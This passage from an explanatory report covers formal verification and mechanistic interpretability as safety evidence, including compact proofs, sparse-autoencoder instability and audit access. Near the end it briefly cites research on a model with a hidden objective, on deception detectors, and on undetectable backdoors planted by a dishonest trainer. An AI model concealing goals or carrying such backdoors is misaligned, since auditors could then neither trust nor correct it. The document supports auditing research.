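### Architectures that are easy to verify

Engineers can also choose a network whose form suits a proof. A two-level lattice network calculates several linear functions, takes the lowest value in each of several groups, and outputs the highest of those. The function t, which linear relaxation could bound only at 0.75 without a split, has this form between −1 and 1:

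t = max(0, min(x, 1 − x))

A verifier can prove that t never exceeds 0.6 by checking the groups one at a time. The first group is always 0. The second exceeds 0.6 only if x > 0.6 and 1 − x > 0.6, and adding these gives 1 > 1.2, which is impossible. Proving an upper limit therefore means solving one small linear problem per group. Proving a lower limit can be harder, because the verifier has to consider combinations of functions from different groups.

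The lattice networks in the verification competition have two inputs and at most 64 linear functions. The largest has 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only because its designer unfolded it into ordinary layers so that general tools could read it. Sixty-four linear functions of two inputs contain just 192 numbers. The designer generated the networks at random, so they provide no evidence that a lattice network can learn a useful task. A camera network in this form would probably need far too many linear functions.

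### Finding the computation inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and internal values. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts such findings as evidence in a safety case, alongside formal verification, and applies quality criteria such as independence, coverage and reproducibility. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares interpretability findings with evidence from behavioural tests.

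A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many units that correspond to one concept, and circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. An explanation in these terms is called faithful if it matches what the network computes. To serve as safety evidence, the explanation must also be faithful on inputs the researchers never examined.

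### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to test an explanation is to build a proof on it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Because only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs are possible, a computer can prove each model's exact accuracy by trying them all, treating the model as a black box.

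The researchers then examined each model's single attention head, which forms a weighted average of information from the four positions. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies the number with the most weight. So 31 gets about 140 times as much weight as 27.

The weighted average alone shortens the proof. For the list (12, 40, 7, 25), the proof checks simpler lists with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number, such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25). If the model is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. This reduces the number of combinations to consider from 64⁴ to about 64³. The shortest proofs also use the finding that larger numbers get more weight, which lets them treat many small numbers together.

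| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the internals | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The model's separate parts and the weighted average | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The bounds get looser because the explanation is only nearly right. One pattern, the size of the number, dominates the matrix that sets the weights and is about 620 times as strong as the next. A short proof keeps that pattern and must assume that everything else takes its most harmful values. Proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds where the main pattern was more dominant, so a more faithful explanation produced a better proof.

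The leftover part also prevented further shortening of the proof. The matrix is a product of several smaller ones. When the researchers simplified each of these separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, so their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. For example, the sum of 100 random errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, is typically about 0.1 in size, but a proof that doesn't use their signs has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise stays small, and the noise can grow with every extra layer. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

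Even the 95.3% bound would be of little use for braking, where a safety case might have to show an error rate of no more than one in a million. The bound leaves 4.7% of lists unproved, although the models fail on only 0.08% of all lists.

Later work on compact proofs has been limited to small problems. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Earlier researchers had described the networks' overall algorithm but either left the ReLU layer unexplained or listed its response to every input, which is no shorter than the layer itself. The paper instead explains the layer as a form of numerical integration. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade mechanistic explanations, because tighter bounds reflect more accurate explanations and shorter proofs reflect simpler ones.

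### Explanations that fail on nearby inputs

For larger models, researchers usually read features from a substitute model, often a sparse autoencoder. This second network converts a layer's values into a short list of active features, then reconstructs the values from that list. People or language models label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tested how much these readings change when a sentence is reworded, using stand-ins for five families of language model. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence were about growing a pathogen. After a minor synonym substitution, they were about workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. In the worst layer, replacing one word left about 9 to 16 of the top 20 features in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 2 to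 11, depending on the model and the stand-in.

Some of that instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym changes. The researchers therefore used a verifier to bound the difference between each layer of GPT-2 and its stand-in over a region of similar sentences. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds lowered the bound on this difference by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features. The bounds apply to one layer at a time and don't yet prove anything about the whole model. Even a faithful stand-in may lack a feature for the dangerous concept an auditor is looking for.

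Circuits have the same weakness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) measured it on vision networks, including a version of the aircraft-taxiing network TaxiNet. A circuit here is a small set of filters (pattern detectors) that keeps the output close to the original when every other filter is set to zero. The usual method checks this on sample images. Hadad, Katz and Bassan instead joined the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and used α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs over a whole neighbourhood of each image.

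| Network for | Sampled circuits that held over the neighbourhood | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 images | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |

The proved circuits all held and were only slightly larger, with about seven filters instead of six for taxiing. Such a proof establishes that the other filters hardly matter near those images, but not what the seven filters compute or whether the aircraft's estimated position is right. A circuit also may not be unique. In a toy example from the paper, one component alone reproduces the network's output, and so does a pair that excludes it.

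### Looking inside driving networks

Two studies from 2026 apply sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving planners. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) examines a planner with a single front camera. Groups of features that tend to be active together revealed whether the route went straight, left or right in 98.3% of scenes. The planner receives the route as an input, so this result shows that the network retains the information, not that it inferred the route from the camera image. In a separate test with fixed routes and past motions, only about a third of the variation in the features depended on the image, alone or in combination with the other inputs.

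Their experiments with edited images are more informative. Turning a green light red in one picture shifted a few features strongly and changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. The researchers then raised individual features by hand to see whether the planner braked harder. The direction of the effect matched the feature's response to the edited image in 61% of cases, while chance would give about half. The correlation was 0.17, so the visual response explains only about 3% of the variation in braking. The planner never controlled a real or simulated car in these tests.

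In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) found that features for a car ahead also influenced one planner's score for obeying traffic lights. They suggest that the planner learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means a junction. In a second planner, removing the rear camera's images did not change the features. A safety case that assumed this planner used that camera for lane changes would be wrong.

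Testers could use findings like these to choose scenarios, such as a red light with no car in front or a car ahead that runs the light. Motzkus and Bernhard also report that switching off features linked to errors improved driving scores without retraining. But they consider it generally infeasible to assign a clear meaning to every feature, so an assessor can't conclude from the labelled features that no dangerous feature remains.

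### What access adds to an audit

All of this work requires access to the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most current third-party evaluations of AI models have only black-box access, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more restrictive about access.

Casper and colleagues describe what auditors would gain from more access to a model. Some of the most effective attacks on closed language models, for example, began as gradient-based attacks on open ones. Auditors who can train a model further can check whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed return after training on a few examples. Internal values can also support a claim that something is absent. If no classifier can predict a user's politics from a chatbot's internal values, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander to users'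 politics than any number of sample conversations.

With the developer's documentation and training data, an auditor can choose tests the developer didn't run and trace a fault to the data behind it. For example, if a pedestrian detector's training records show very few images from wet evenings, the auditor should test those conditions first.

Developers worry that audits will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can either run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do.

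*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Query outputs show what the system actually does, whereas an auditor may misinterpret its weights. Queries are also less likely to expose secrets.

There is still little evidence on how much deeper access improves audits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result does not show that the weights made the difference. The same paper cites a comparison in which deception detectors that used internal values were only slightly better than those that did not. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) examines 60 audit cases and includes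 a control in which the internal evidence belongs to the wrong case, to test whether such evidence does more than make an audit seem authoritative. It does not claim that white-box access generally improves audits.

Inspection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain learning algorithms and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant flaws that no feasible inspection will detect, even with access to the complete weights and training data.

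### Access, understanding and proof

The engineers who trained the braking car's camera network have always had full access to it, but they still don't know whether its distance estimate can be more than 5 m too long. Interpretability might show them that the estimate depends on a lorry's apparent width and on where its wheels meet the road. That would suggest tests, such as a lorry on a slope, but it would not establish how large the error can get. To establish that, they would have to bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out, and the shortest proofs failed to do this even for a network that picks the largest of four numbers.

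A claim about a network can also be proved without understanding how the network works. The tightest bound for those small networks came from trying every input, and α,β-CROWN certifies image classifiers without explaining how they recognise images. An assessor who receives a network's weights as safety evidence should therefore ask which claim the weights support, and whether the developer has tested, explained or proved that claim.
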